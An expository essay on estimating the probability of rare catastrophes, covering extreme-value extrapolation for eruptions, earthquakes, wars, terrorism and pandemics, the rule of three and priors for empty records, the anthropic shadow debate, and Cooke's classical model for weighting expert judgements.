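In *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Deligne, Coles and Sparks fitted a model to eruptions from the last 10,000 years. The model worked well only up to magnitude 7 and failed when extrapolated further. It implied a maximum eruption size far below that of eruptions known from rock, such as the one that left the Fish Canyon Tuff in Colorado.

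The three researchers attributed the failure to a different mechanism above M7, but a short record could also explain it. If super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years on average, a span of 10,000 years has a 56% chance of containing none. A curve fitted to a span with none may bend down too early and make a real hazard look impossible.

### Tohoku and the dispute over hazard maps

Experts can also set an upper limit themselves, with the same risk. Before 2011, the largest earthquakes expected off the Tohoku coast in Japan's official hazard maps had magnitudes between 7 and 8. The mapmakers had divided the fault into segments and assumed that these would not break together. On 11 March 2011, five segments broke together in a magnitude 9 earthquake, which released about 150 times the energy of the magnitude 7.5 earthquake the mapmakers had expected off part of that coast. The tsunami overtopped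 10-metre sea walls, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing.

*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) traces the mistake of ruling out magnitude 9 earthquakes off Tohoku, Japan, to a pattern published in 1980. Earthquakes that large seemed to occur only where a young plate slides quickly beneath another. But they happen less than once a decade worldwide, and seismologists have had instruments that can measure them reliably only since about 1950, so the largest earthquake known on each fault was a poor guide to the largest possible. In 2004 a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the pattern allowed only about magnitude 8, and the pattern disappeared when newer data were used.

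Geologists had found deposits from a huge tsunami that hit Tohoku in 869, and satellite measurements showed strain building up on the fault, but the mapmakers had not yet incorporated these findings.

Stein, Geller and Liu argue that the problem is general, since the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China and the 2010 Haiti earthquake also struck places that maps had marked as fairly safe. They concede that this sample is biased against the maps because it includes only places where a large earthquake happened.

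In an earlier opinion piece, Stein and others had called for Japan's map and its methods to be discarded. Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the method. They said the critics had confused a hazard map, which gives the probability of a certain strength of shaking at each place, with observations of where earthquakes occur. They and other defenders also pointed out that a probabilistic map allows for rare events, such as the damaging shaking that the Japanese map had given less than a 0.1% chance of occurring in the affected area within 30 years.

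*Metrics for Assessing Earthquake-Hazard Map Performance* (Stein, Spencer and Brooks, 2015) argues that mapmakers don't act as if an unexpected earthquake were a chance event consistent with their map. They usually redraw the map afterward to show a higher hazard, whereas nobody recalculates the odds of a lottery because somebody won.

*Bayes and BOGSAT* (2015) explains that how much one event should change an estimate depends on how sure the mapmakers were beforehand. Suppose they expect a large earthquake on a fault every 50 years, a yearly rate of 0.02, and one strikes only a year after the last. If they were fairly sure of that rate, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the paper's formula lowers the return period only to 47 years. If the standard deviation was 0.02, the return period drops to about 26 years.

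Bad luck is a reasonable defence of the shaking estimate but not of the maximum magnitude, because the mapmakers had ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake. The earthquake showed that their assumption about the maximum was wrong. This doesn't discredit probabilistic mapping in general, because the same calculation works with a higher maximum.

Testing the probabilities themselves requires many sites. If a map gives each site a 10% chance of shaking above some level in 50 years, about 10% of sites should shake that strongly in that time. The test can be hard to interpret because one earthquake shakes many neighbouring sites at once and old records are unreliable. Stein, Spencer and Brooks found that Italian maps predicted much stronger shaking than a 2,200-year historical catalogue shows, and they think problems with the catalogue are the most likely explanation.

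### Rocks that should have fallen

Some boulders balance on bases so narrow that a strong earthquake would topple them. Their survival limits how strong past shaking could have been, over periods much longer than any written record. Rood, Rood and colleagues (2020), in *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, studied seven such boulders near the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California.

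The researchers used each rock's geometry to estimate its probability of toppling at different strengths of shaking. They measured beryllium-10, an isotope that builds up in rock exposed to cosmic rays, to find out how long each rock had been so fragile. The hazard model has many versions, which combine different assumptions about faults and shaking. The researchers discarded the versions under which the rocks had less than a 5% chance of surviving.

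Suppose one version of an earthquake model predicts shaking strong enough to topple a certain rock every 5,000 years on average. If the rock has stood for 20,000 years, its chance of survival under that version is exp(−4), or about 2%, so the version fails. At Diablo Canyon, discarding the versions that failed lowered the estimate of the shaking expected once every 10,000 years by 27% and narrowed its uncertainty range by 49%.

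A later study applied the method to rocks 15 kilometres from the San Andreas fault. The estimate of the shaking expected about once in 10,000 years fell by 65%, according to Imperial College London's *'Rock recorders' reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for Los Angeles* (2024). Anna Rood, who led the study, said such a large mismatch raises questions about how well scientists understand earthquakes.

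Fragile rocks that are still standing provide an independent test of the extrapolation, because they weren't used to build the hazard model. They can reveal that a model has overestimated the shaking, but not that it has underestimated it, which was the problem at Tohoku. Fragile rocks also survive mainly where past shaking happened to be mild, so the sites available for study may not be typical.

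### Why asteroids are easier

Asteroid impacts are probably the hazard best suited to this kind of estimate. Sensors record metre-sized rocks exploding in the atmosphere every year. Large impacts are rare, but telescopes can count the asteroids that could cause them. Surveys have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Astronomers estimate the number of undiscovered smaller ones from how often new searches find asteroids that are already in the catalogue.

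Astronomers can observe both small impacts and large asteroids, so they can estimate how often mid-sized impacts occur by interpolating between the two instead of extrapolating. Craters on the Moon provide a separate check on these estimates over much longer periods. Volcanologists, by contrast, cannot count the magma chambers that will produce the next hundred super-eruptions.

Astronomers can estimate the impact hazard from a count of asteroids because the physics is well understood. Gravity determines the asteroids' orbits, which they use to calculate how often objects of each size should hit Earth. An impact's energy depends on the object's mass and speed. An asteroid 300 metres across with a density of three tonnes per cubic metre has a mass of about 42 million tonnes. At 20 kilometres per second, it carries as much energy as 2,000 million tonnes of TNT. RAND's assessment estimated that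 impacts of this size occur about once every 100,000 years. *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* reports that over periods shorter than 100,000 years, explosive eruptions are considerably more frequent than impacts of similar energy.

The estimate is less certain for comets that arrive from the outer solar system with little warning, and for anything that depends on people. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that we can reliably estimate the chance of a very large asteroid hitting Earth but not the chance that humanity would deflect it.

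### Wars

In the mid-20th century, Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars begin at random at a steady rate and that their sizes follow a power law. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Both fitted the data, although the power law held only for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Above that size, wars ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times rarer, which corresponds to a shape parameter ξ of about 1.9.

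If the process that produces wars stays the same, the chance of at least one war in a century with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million, is 43%. Weapons, alliances, trade and the number of states have all changed since 1823, however, so the process may have changed too. There were 19 wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths between 1823 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003.

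Clauset simulated many histories in which the process that produces wars never changed. In 62% of them, a stretch as long and as peaceful as the post-war period appeared by chance. If large wars continue at the slower post-war rate, it would take roughly another 100 years to show statistically that the process had changed. The 43% estimate therefore assumes that the process hasn't changed, which the data can't confirm or refute for generations. Clauset says that he can't rule out a change and can't explain why the pattern looks so stable.

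In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism behind the sizes of wars by following yearly battle deaths within wars from 1946 to 2008. They divided each year's deaths by the previous year's to get an escalation factor. A tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall, and a few large rises in a row can turn a small war into an enormous one. Simulated wars without escalation never became large enough to match history.

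Civil wars tended to calm down once they became very large, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating. Fitting one curve to both kinds would therefore combine distributions with different tails. But the evidence on wars between states is limited, because only 18 lasted long enough to provide escalation factors.

### Terrorist attacks

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next-deadliest terrorist event. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether an attack that large should have been expected. They removed the September 11 attacks from a database of 13,274 deadly events from 1968 to 2007. They then repeatedly drew random samples from the rest, fitted a tail distribution to each, and calculated the chance of at least one attack of that size.

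Clauset and Woodard estimated the probability of an attack at least as deadly as September 11 at 11% to 35% over the whole period of their data, so the attacks were not a statistical outlier. They compared several tail curves because the data could not distinguish a power law from two of the alternatives, and much of the range reflects that uncertainty.

Even a wide range can be too narrow. In a published discussion of the paper, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data for which the true probability was known. The method's 90% intervals should have contained that probability 90% of the time. They came close in four of the six set-ups, but in the other two they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

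Cui and colleagues also objected to the assumption that attacks are independent draws from a distribution that is the same everywhere and never changes. Another published discussion of the paper gives the example of US presidential assassinations. A forecast made in 1864 from past data alone would have predicted none over the next 40 years, but there were three.

The assumption matters more the further the curve is extended. As an illustration, titotal extended the terrorism curve to the whole of humanity and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from an attack within 50 years. He advises against taking this number seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight downward bend would make the answer at least 1,000 times smaller, and the slope varied a lot over the period the data cover.

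### Pandemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. They fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 that killed more than about 200,000 and estimated a shape parameter of 1.62. A shape parameter above 1 implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because a disease can't kill more people than exist.

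To deal with this, they transformed the data before fitting the curve. If H is the world's population and L is a small minimum size, they replaced each death toll y with

z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)].

For a disease that kills a small fraction of humanity, the transformed death toll z is almost the same as the actual toll y. As y approaches the whole population, z goes to infinity, so an unbounded curve can describe z while y stays within its limit. Converting z back to y gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for pandemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the historical sample.

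The standard error of the shape is 0.52, so the data are compatible with values from about 0.6 to 2.6, some of which imply a finite average even without the population limit. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that the data are explained equally well by a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve and the average is finite. Artificial log-normal data reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law.

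Corral also found that the tail looks thinner as the threshold rises, whereas a true power law would keep the same exponent. A log-normal tail can still produce enormous pandemics, but it makes the most extreme ones less likely than the power law does.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied four centuries of records and found that the rate of epidemics has varied widely too. In an early summary of that work, Marani and colleagues put the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza at between 0.27% and 1.75%, depending on the period since 1600, or a return period of 57 to 370 years.

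### Conditions for a useful extrapolation

The number of events above the threshold limits how precisely the shape parameter ξ can be estimated. With n events, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. For the river with ξ = 0.25 and 40 floods, that is 0.2. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 625 floods, or more than six centuries of measurements at one flood a year. Researchers can generate that many observations on demand when they apply extreme value methods to language models, but not when they study historical plagues.

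As with eruptions, extrapolation also requires that the same mechanism produce events of all the sizes involved. Analysts can partly check this by raising the minimum size of event they include and seeing whether the shape of the fitted distribution stays the same, but only up to the largest event on record. For larger events they need outside evidence, such as asteroids in orbit or the deposits of an ancient tsunami.

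Extrapolation also depends on stationarity, meaning that the process producing the events stays the same over time. Orbits and plate movements change slowly enough to meet this condition. Wars, attacks and epidemics depend on weapons, politics and medicine, which can change the risk before new catastrophes provide evidence of the change.

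## What follows from a catastrophe never having happened

Fitting a curve to the largest events requires at least a few of them. Humanity has never gone extinct, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no AI system has caused a global disaster. An empty record still limits how high the rate can be, because frequent events would probably have happened by now.

### The rule of three

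Under the Poisson model, the chance of no events in n years is exp(−λn), where λ is the yearly rate. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record, set this chance to 5%:

exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/n per year on the rate of a catastrophe that has not happened in n years. At any higher rate, n years without one would have had less than a 5% chance.

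The rule works for patients as well as years. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a contrast agent, long used by radiologists, that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent caused no such reaction in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound on its risk of 3/167, or 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's known risk. The result therefore can't show that the new agent is safer, or even that it isn't much worse.

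Drug companies use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that treating the rule's upper bound as an estimate can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

### Why the best guess depends on the prior

A best guess is harder to get than a bound, because the observed frequency is zero, which is too low for anything that could happen. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, studied detectors that register no counts, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics, and concluded that the problem needs a Bayesian one, which requires choosing a prior.

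In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This leads to his rule of succession: after s events in n trials, the probability of an event in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Another common default, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on probabilities close to 0 and 1 and gives (s + ½)/(n + 1).

Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior both estimate the probability as (*s* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*), where *s* is the number of events in *n* trials. The prior has the same effect as adding *a* + *b* imaginary trials, *a* of which produced the event. Laplace's rule sets *a* and *b* to 1, and the Jeffreys prior sets them to ½. With four real events, switching from Laplace's rule to the Jeffreys prior lowers the numerator only from 5 to 4.5. With no real events, the numerator is just *a*, so the switch roughly halves the estimate even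 when the record is long.

For the new contrast agent, which caused no reactions in 167 patients, Laplace's rule gives a risk of 0.59% and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.30%. Winkler and colleagues consider both priors unrealistic because, before any data, they assume a 50% chance that the agent harms more than half of all patients. The researchers instead chose a prior that averaged 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and gave a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. Their resulting estimate is 0.022%, about 27 times lower than Laplace's. This approach is sensible if the new agent resembles the old one, but a hazard with no predecessor has no earlier risk on which to base a prior.

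The bound also depends on the prior if we read it as a 95% probability. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that only two of the common default priors, Laplace's and one named after Zellner, agree with the rule of three.

Laplace knew that his rule ignored everything except the count. He applied it to the sunrise, assuming 5,000 years of recorded mornings, and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds would be far higher for anyone who understood what causes day and night.

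Using the upper bound out of caution can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. At that upper bound, Casey had only about a 2% chance of having the disorder, which affects about one baby in 250,000. With Winkler and colleagues' estimate of one false positive in 14,000, the chance was about 5%.

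### Three empty records

The table applies these formulas to three catastrophes that haven't happened. All figures are per year.

| Event | Years without it | Upper bound (3/n) | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from natural causes | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Nuclear war | 81 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| World-scale AI disaster | 4 | 0.75 events | 17% | 10% |

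Human survival is by far the strongest record of this kind. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from fossils of modern humans in Ethiopia that are about 195,000 years old. If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 87,000, our species would have had a one-in-ten chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. They conclude that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the probable upper bound to 1 in 870,000.

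This approach covers natural hazards that nobody has thought of, unlike a list of known ones such as asteroids and eruptions. It requires only that the risk has stayed the same or fallen. Natural extinction is probably less likely now because people are more numerous and widespread than their ancestors were, but a lower risk doesn't invalidate an upper bound.

Given the 17,000-year return period for super-eruptions, humanity has lived through about 12 of them in 200,000 years. Applied to eruptions instead of years, the rule of three gives a chance of at most about 3/12, or 25%, that a super-eruption causes human extinction.

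The nuclear record is much weaker evidence. At the upper bound of 3.7% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next century would be 98%. Averaging over all the rates that remain possible gives 55% with Laplace's prior and 33% with the Jeffreys prior, so two people who agree on every fact about the past 81 years could disagree this much just because they chose different default priors. The bound also applies only to the average rate since 1945, and arsenals and alliances have changed a great deal in that time. A count of wars also leaves out near misses, which are additional evidence.

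For AI, the record is almost useless. Chatbots came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the four years since then have passed without a world-scale disaster, such as one that killed millions of people. The rule of three therefore excludes only rates above 0.75 a year, or one disaster every 16 months. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster thought the yearly rate was equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The chance of four years without a disaster was 67% under the first rate and 99.6% under the second, so she should now give the higher rate a 40% probability instead of 50%. It would take 300 years without a disaster to bring the upper bound down to 1% a year, and AI systems and their uses change so fast that even these four years are hardly comparable with one another.

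### The anthropic shadow

Humans can't find their own extinction in the historical record, because no one would be left to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the record therefore understates the risk of events that could have wiped us out.

In a simple model, a catastrophe happens in some period with probability P = 0.5, and humanity survives it with probability Q = 0.1. Among 1,000 planets like ours, a catastrophe would strike 500, and people would survive on only 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets where nothing happened. Of the 550 planets with someone left to study the past, 50, or 9.1%, would have a catastrophe in their record. The true probability is 50%, 5.5 times as high.

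In general, the true probability is (1 − P + PQ)/Q times the frequency in the survivors' records. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing from historical frequencies about events that would certainly have killed everyone. They expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, super-eruptions, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that those estimates rely on evidence from Earth.

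The bias would be tiny for catastrophes that humanity would usually survive. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, Q would be 0.999 and the correction would be at most about 0.1%. The nuclear record is weak evidence because it is short.

### Is survival evidence?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed, even for the deadliest events. Suppose a planet's history covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which its people survived. As before, people have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Under one hypothesis, the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2. Under the other, it is 1 in 11, which matches the record.

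| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the lower rate |
| One eruption in the record, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |

The second row contains the anthropic shadow, since among survivors a record with a single eruption favours the higher rate. But survival would have been very unlikely at that rate, and this outweighs the shadow. The overall odds of 72 to 1 are the same as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 flips, where nobody's survival depended on the result. The blog post *Against Anthropic Shadow* splits the evidence in the same way and finds the same omission.

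Researchers disagree about whether our survival counts as evidence about the rate of catastrophes. Ćirković and colleagues take survival as given and ask what survivors would see. Thomas counts it as evidence because we know we survived, and a high rate would have made that unlikely. Similarly, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats a person's own survival as some evidence that a large share of humanity survived.

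Thomas illustrates the choice with a study of people who eat a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher picks them at random when they're young and all of them reach 100, he learns a lot about the diet. He learns little if he seeks out centenarians on the diet and finds that none of them died young of a heart attack, and according to the shadow argument, humanity is like these centenarians.

To test whether that's right, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's eruptions and would have existed even if Earth's people had died out. She can clearly count their survival as evidence of a low eruption rate. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history. He differs only in knowing that he is Jack rather than Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect anyone's estimate of the rate.

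Thomas's argument depends on a contested view about how to reason when an event affects how many people exist. Suppose Jill forgot who she was and knew only that she was a person. Learning that she was Jill would then make her more confident in histories with fewer people, where Earth's people died out early, because she'd have had a better chance of being any particular person in them. She can match her beliefs to the physical chance of an eruption before she learns who she is or afterwards, but not both. Thomas chooses the second, because that is how people ordinarily reason about coins, and he expects others to object.

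*Against Anthropic Shadow* describes a way to rescue the original argument, but it works only if we assume that there are a great many inhabited planets and make a very specific choice about which observers to compare ourselves with. With enough planets, some observers survive however frequent catastrophes are. If we then reason as though we were picked at random from the survivors, we learn nothing about the risk from our own survival. That seems like a lot to assume for the sake of a correction, and Thomas's account is simpler.

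The dispute matters less for the extinction bound than one might expect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that a species may take a long time to become able to study its own past, so that only species with long histories ever do. They modelled gaining this ability as a chance event. Even when they made that event extremely improbable, the bound loosened only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because, if extinction were very likely, the few species that gained the ability would have done so quickly, before dying out, and would have short histories, unlike ours.

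The correction becomes large only if the step is very unlikely to happen early. If it always takes 200,000 years, every species that can ask the question will have survived that long, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a delay implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas argues that even a fixed delay would require no correction, because a long and safe period of development is evidence of a low risk.

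### Records from the Moon and other species

Some records would look much the same whether or not our ancestors had survived, so both sides of the dispute can use them. Lunar craters are one example, since the impacts that form them harm no one on Earth, and they erode far more slowly than craters on Earth do. But Ćirković and colleagues point out that scientists can't yet date large numbers of lunar craters precisely, and that most of the big ones formed during an unusual bombardment about four billion years ago. The Moon also has no record of hazards specific to Earth, such as super-eruptions.

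The extinction records of other species provide a broader check on the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found estimates for mammals of at most 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. The typical human-like species lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Both figures imply a risk well below the bound. Because some of these species died out, we can also use their record to estimate an actual rate, which we can't do with humanity's own record. But this evidence is still subject to some survivorship bias, since a disaster that killed every mammal would have killed our ancestors too.

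The hardest case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see its effects elsewhere. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, used the date of Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, as indirect evidence. If such events often sterilized whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. At 95% confidence, Earth's late formation rules out an average interval shorter than 2.5 billion years. Thomas simply applies the reasoning behind the rule of three to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang and gets a minimum of 4.5 billion. Allowing for the anthropic shadow therefore changes the answer by less than a factor of two.

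### Why a new technology needs its own record

A long record of survival limits the total risk over the whole period. If the yearly rate changes, the rule of three implies only that the yearly rates add up to less than 3. That total could be spread evenly over 200,000 years, or it could all come from the past 81 years, at 3.7% a year, or from the past four, at 0.75 a year. The 200,000 years before 1945 therefore don't help limit the estimated risk from a hazard that began that year.

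Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this limit and suspect that the risks humans create are larger than the natural ones. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, though this was only his own judgement. If we assume, for illustration, that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, even his lower figure would mean an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious bound for natural causes.

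Some hazards are only partly natural. A new disease can spread much further now that people fly, and an asteroid explosion might be mistaken for a nuclear attack and provoke retaliation. The natural record is still somewhat useful for these hazards, because it shows how much modern conditions would have to raise the risk for a given estimate to be right. Someone who claims that natural diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern life has made them between 14 and 870 times as dangerous, depending on which bound they use.

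The absence of a past catastrophe can put an upper limit on the estimated risk from a new technology if nature has already done the same thing more often. Physicists have considered whether particle accelerators could trigger vacuum decay or create something else that destroys the Earth. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, according to a safety report that Tegmark and Bostrom cite. They combined that ratio with a natural rate of no more than one disaster per billion years to calculate that the risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion per year. No natural process resembles a nuclear arsenal or an AI system closely enough to allow the same calculation.

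## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

When a hazard has no useful record and no natural counterpart, analysts often ask experts for probabilities. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this for reactor accidents and opened the process to scientific review. Colson and Cooke (2018) recount in *Expert Elicitation* that the experts disagreed widely, which raised the question of whom to believe.

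Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, checking and combining expert judgements. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and his colleagues developed a version called the classical model. Experts answer two kinds of questions: target questions, which the organisers need answered, and seed questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon find out. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight on the target questions.

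In one study, researchers wanted to know how much damage invasive species had done in the North American Great Lakes since the St Lawrence Seaway opened the lakes to ocean shipping. Nobody can measure what the fish catch would have been without the Seaway, so nine experts estimated it. The experts also answered 13 seed questions about figures for 2006, such as the weight of fish landed and the number of days anglers spent fishing. Government agencies published those figures only after the experts had answered.

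Good seed questions are hard to find. General-knowledge questions, such as what the population of Venice is, don't work, because experts answer them no better than anyone else and their scores on them don't predict how well they do in their own field. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank questions about unpublished figures from the same subject the experts are assessing as the best kind, and questions about past data from a neighbouring subject as a last resort.

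Asking the experts to rate one another would be easier, but Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which these ratings were related to experience and publications but not to performance.

### From answers to weights

For each question, an expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which she assigns probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

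The calibration score measures how well those probabilities match the seeds. Let N be the number of seed questions, s₁ to s₄ the shares of true answers that fell in each interval, and p₁ to p₄ the expected shares of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The mismatch is

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

where an empty interval adds zero. D is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, D approximately follows a standard curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as D through bad luck. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

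An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst sets an overall range that covers every expert's values and the true answer if known, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of this range that an expert's four intervals take up, her information score for the question is

K = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

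and the model averages K over the seed questions. The true answers hardly affect it. An expert can get a high information score just by placing her three values close together.

Her weight is then

w = C × K if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise,

divided by the sum of all the experts' weights so that the total is 1. The cut-off α has a theoretical purpose. With it, experts who answer many questions get their highest expected weight by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't say how high α should be, so the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting combination on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeps the best.

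To answer a target question, the model takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their three values instead is simpler but can produce a range that none of the experts believes. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6. Colson and Cooke tested this shortcut on 33 panels, and in 18 of them its calibration score was below 0.05.

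### Two experts and ten questions

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions whose answers are percentages. For every question, both experts put the middle value at 50, but expert A gives a 90% range of 45 to 55 and expert B gives one of 30 to 70. The overall range is 0 to 100.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 4, 1 |
| Mismatch D | 15.0 | 0.89 |
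| Calibration C | 0.0018 | 0.83 |
| Information K | 1.76 | 0.55 |
| C × K | 0.0032 | 0.46 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 0.7% | 99.3% |

A's ranges are a quarter as wide as B's, so her information score is about three times as high. But six of the ten answers fell outside her ranges, when she should have expected one. Her calibration score is about 1/460 of B's, so B gets nearly all the weight. A gets no weight at all if the cut-off is set between their calibration scores.

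If A then gives a 1% chance that a dam's leakage will exceed a dangerous level and B gives 20%, equal weighting produces 10.5%, while the classical model produces 19.9%.

The calibration score falls steeply as misses increase. An expert whose answers fell 2, 3, 3, 2 would have two more misses than B and score 0.10, about an eighth of B's score. Two further misses would divide the score by more than 50. The model's designers wanted this steep drop because it stops experts from making up for poor calibration with narrow ranges. It also means that a few questions can decide whose judgments count.

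But small differences between good scores mean little. Hanea and Nane give the example of two experts with the same ten 90% ranges. One had a pattern of 1, 4, 4, 1 and scored 0.83. The other got four middle values exactly right, but the model counts an exact hit as falling below the middle, so this expert had a pattern of 1, 6, 2, 1 and scored 0.39. Hanea and Nane also show that the chi-squared curve fits poorly with only ten seeds. They recommend at least 15, and treat any score above about 0.05 as good.

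### Most experts score badly

In the Great Lakes study, the nine experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. Two experts received all the weight, 65% and 35%. Their combined distribution had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.044 when all nine counted equally. The central estimates were similar either way, but the equal-weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

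Such low scores are common. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 panels from 2006 to March 2015, most of which used about ten seed questions. The experts were established specialists answering questions in their own fields, but only 87 of 320 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Still, about four-fifths of the panels had at least one expert who scored above 0.05, so it might be useful to identify those experts.

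In a European panel on how radioactive material moves through soil, every expert and every combination of experts did badly on the 31 seed questions. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, reviewed the questions and answers, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the poor results to a small panel and bad luck.

### Do the weights improve the answers?

Cooke and Goossens collected 45 panels, with 521 experts in total, on subjects from nuclear safety to option trading. They used the product of calibration and information to compare three ways of using each panel: the classical model's weights, equal weights, and the best expert alone. The classical model beat both alternatives in 27 panels. In another 15 it tied with the best expert because it gave that expert all the weight. Equal weights came first in one panel, and the best expert beat the model in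 two.

This comparison favours the classical model. As *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, it used the same seed questions and the same formula to set the weights and to judge them. Checking the experts' answers to the target questions would avoid this problem, but experts are consulted because the true answers are unavailable. According to Colson and Cooke, researchers later observed the true answers for only two of the 45 panels and none of the 33 newer ones.

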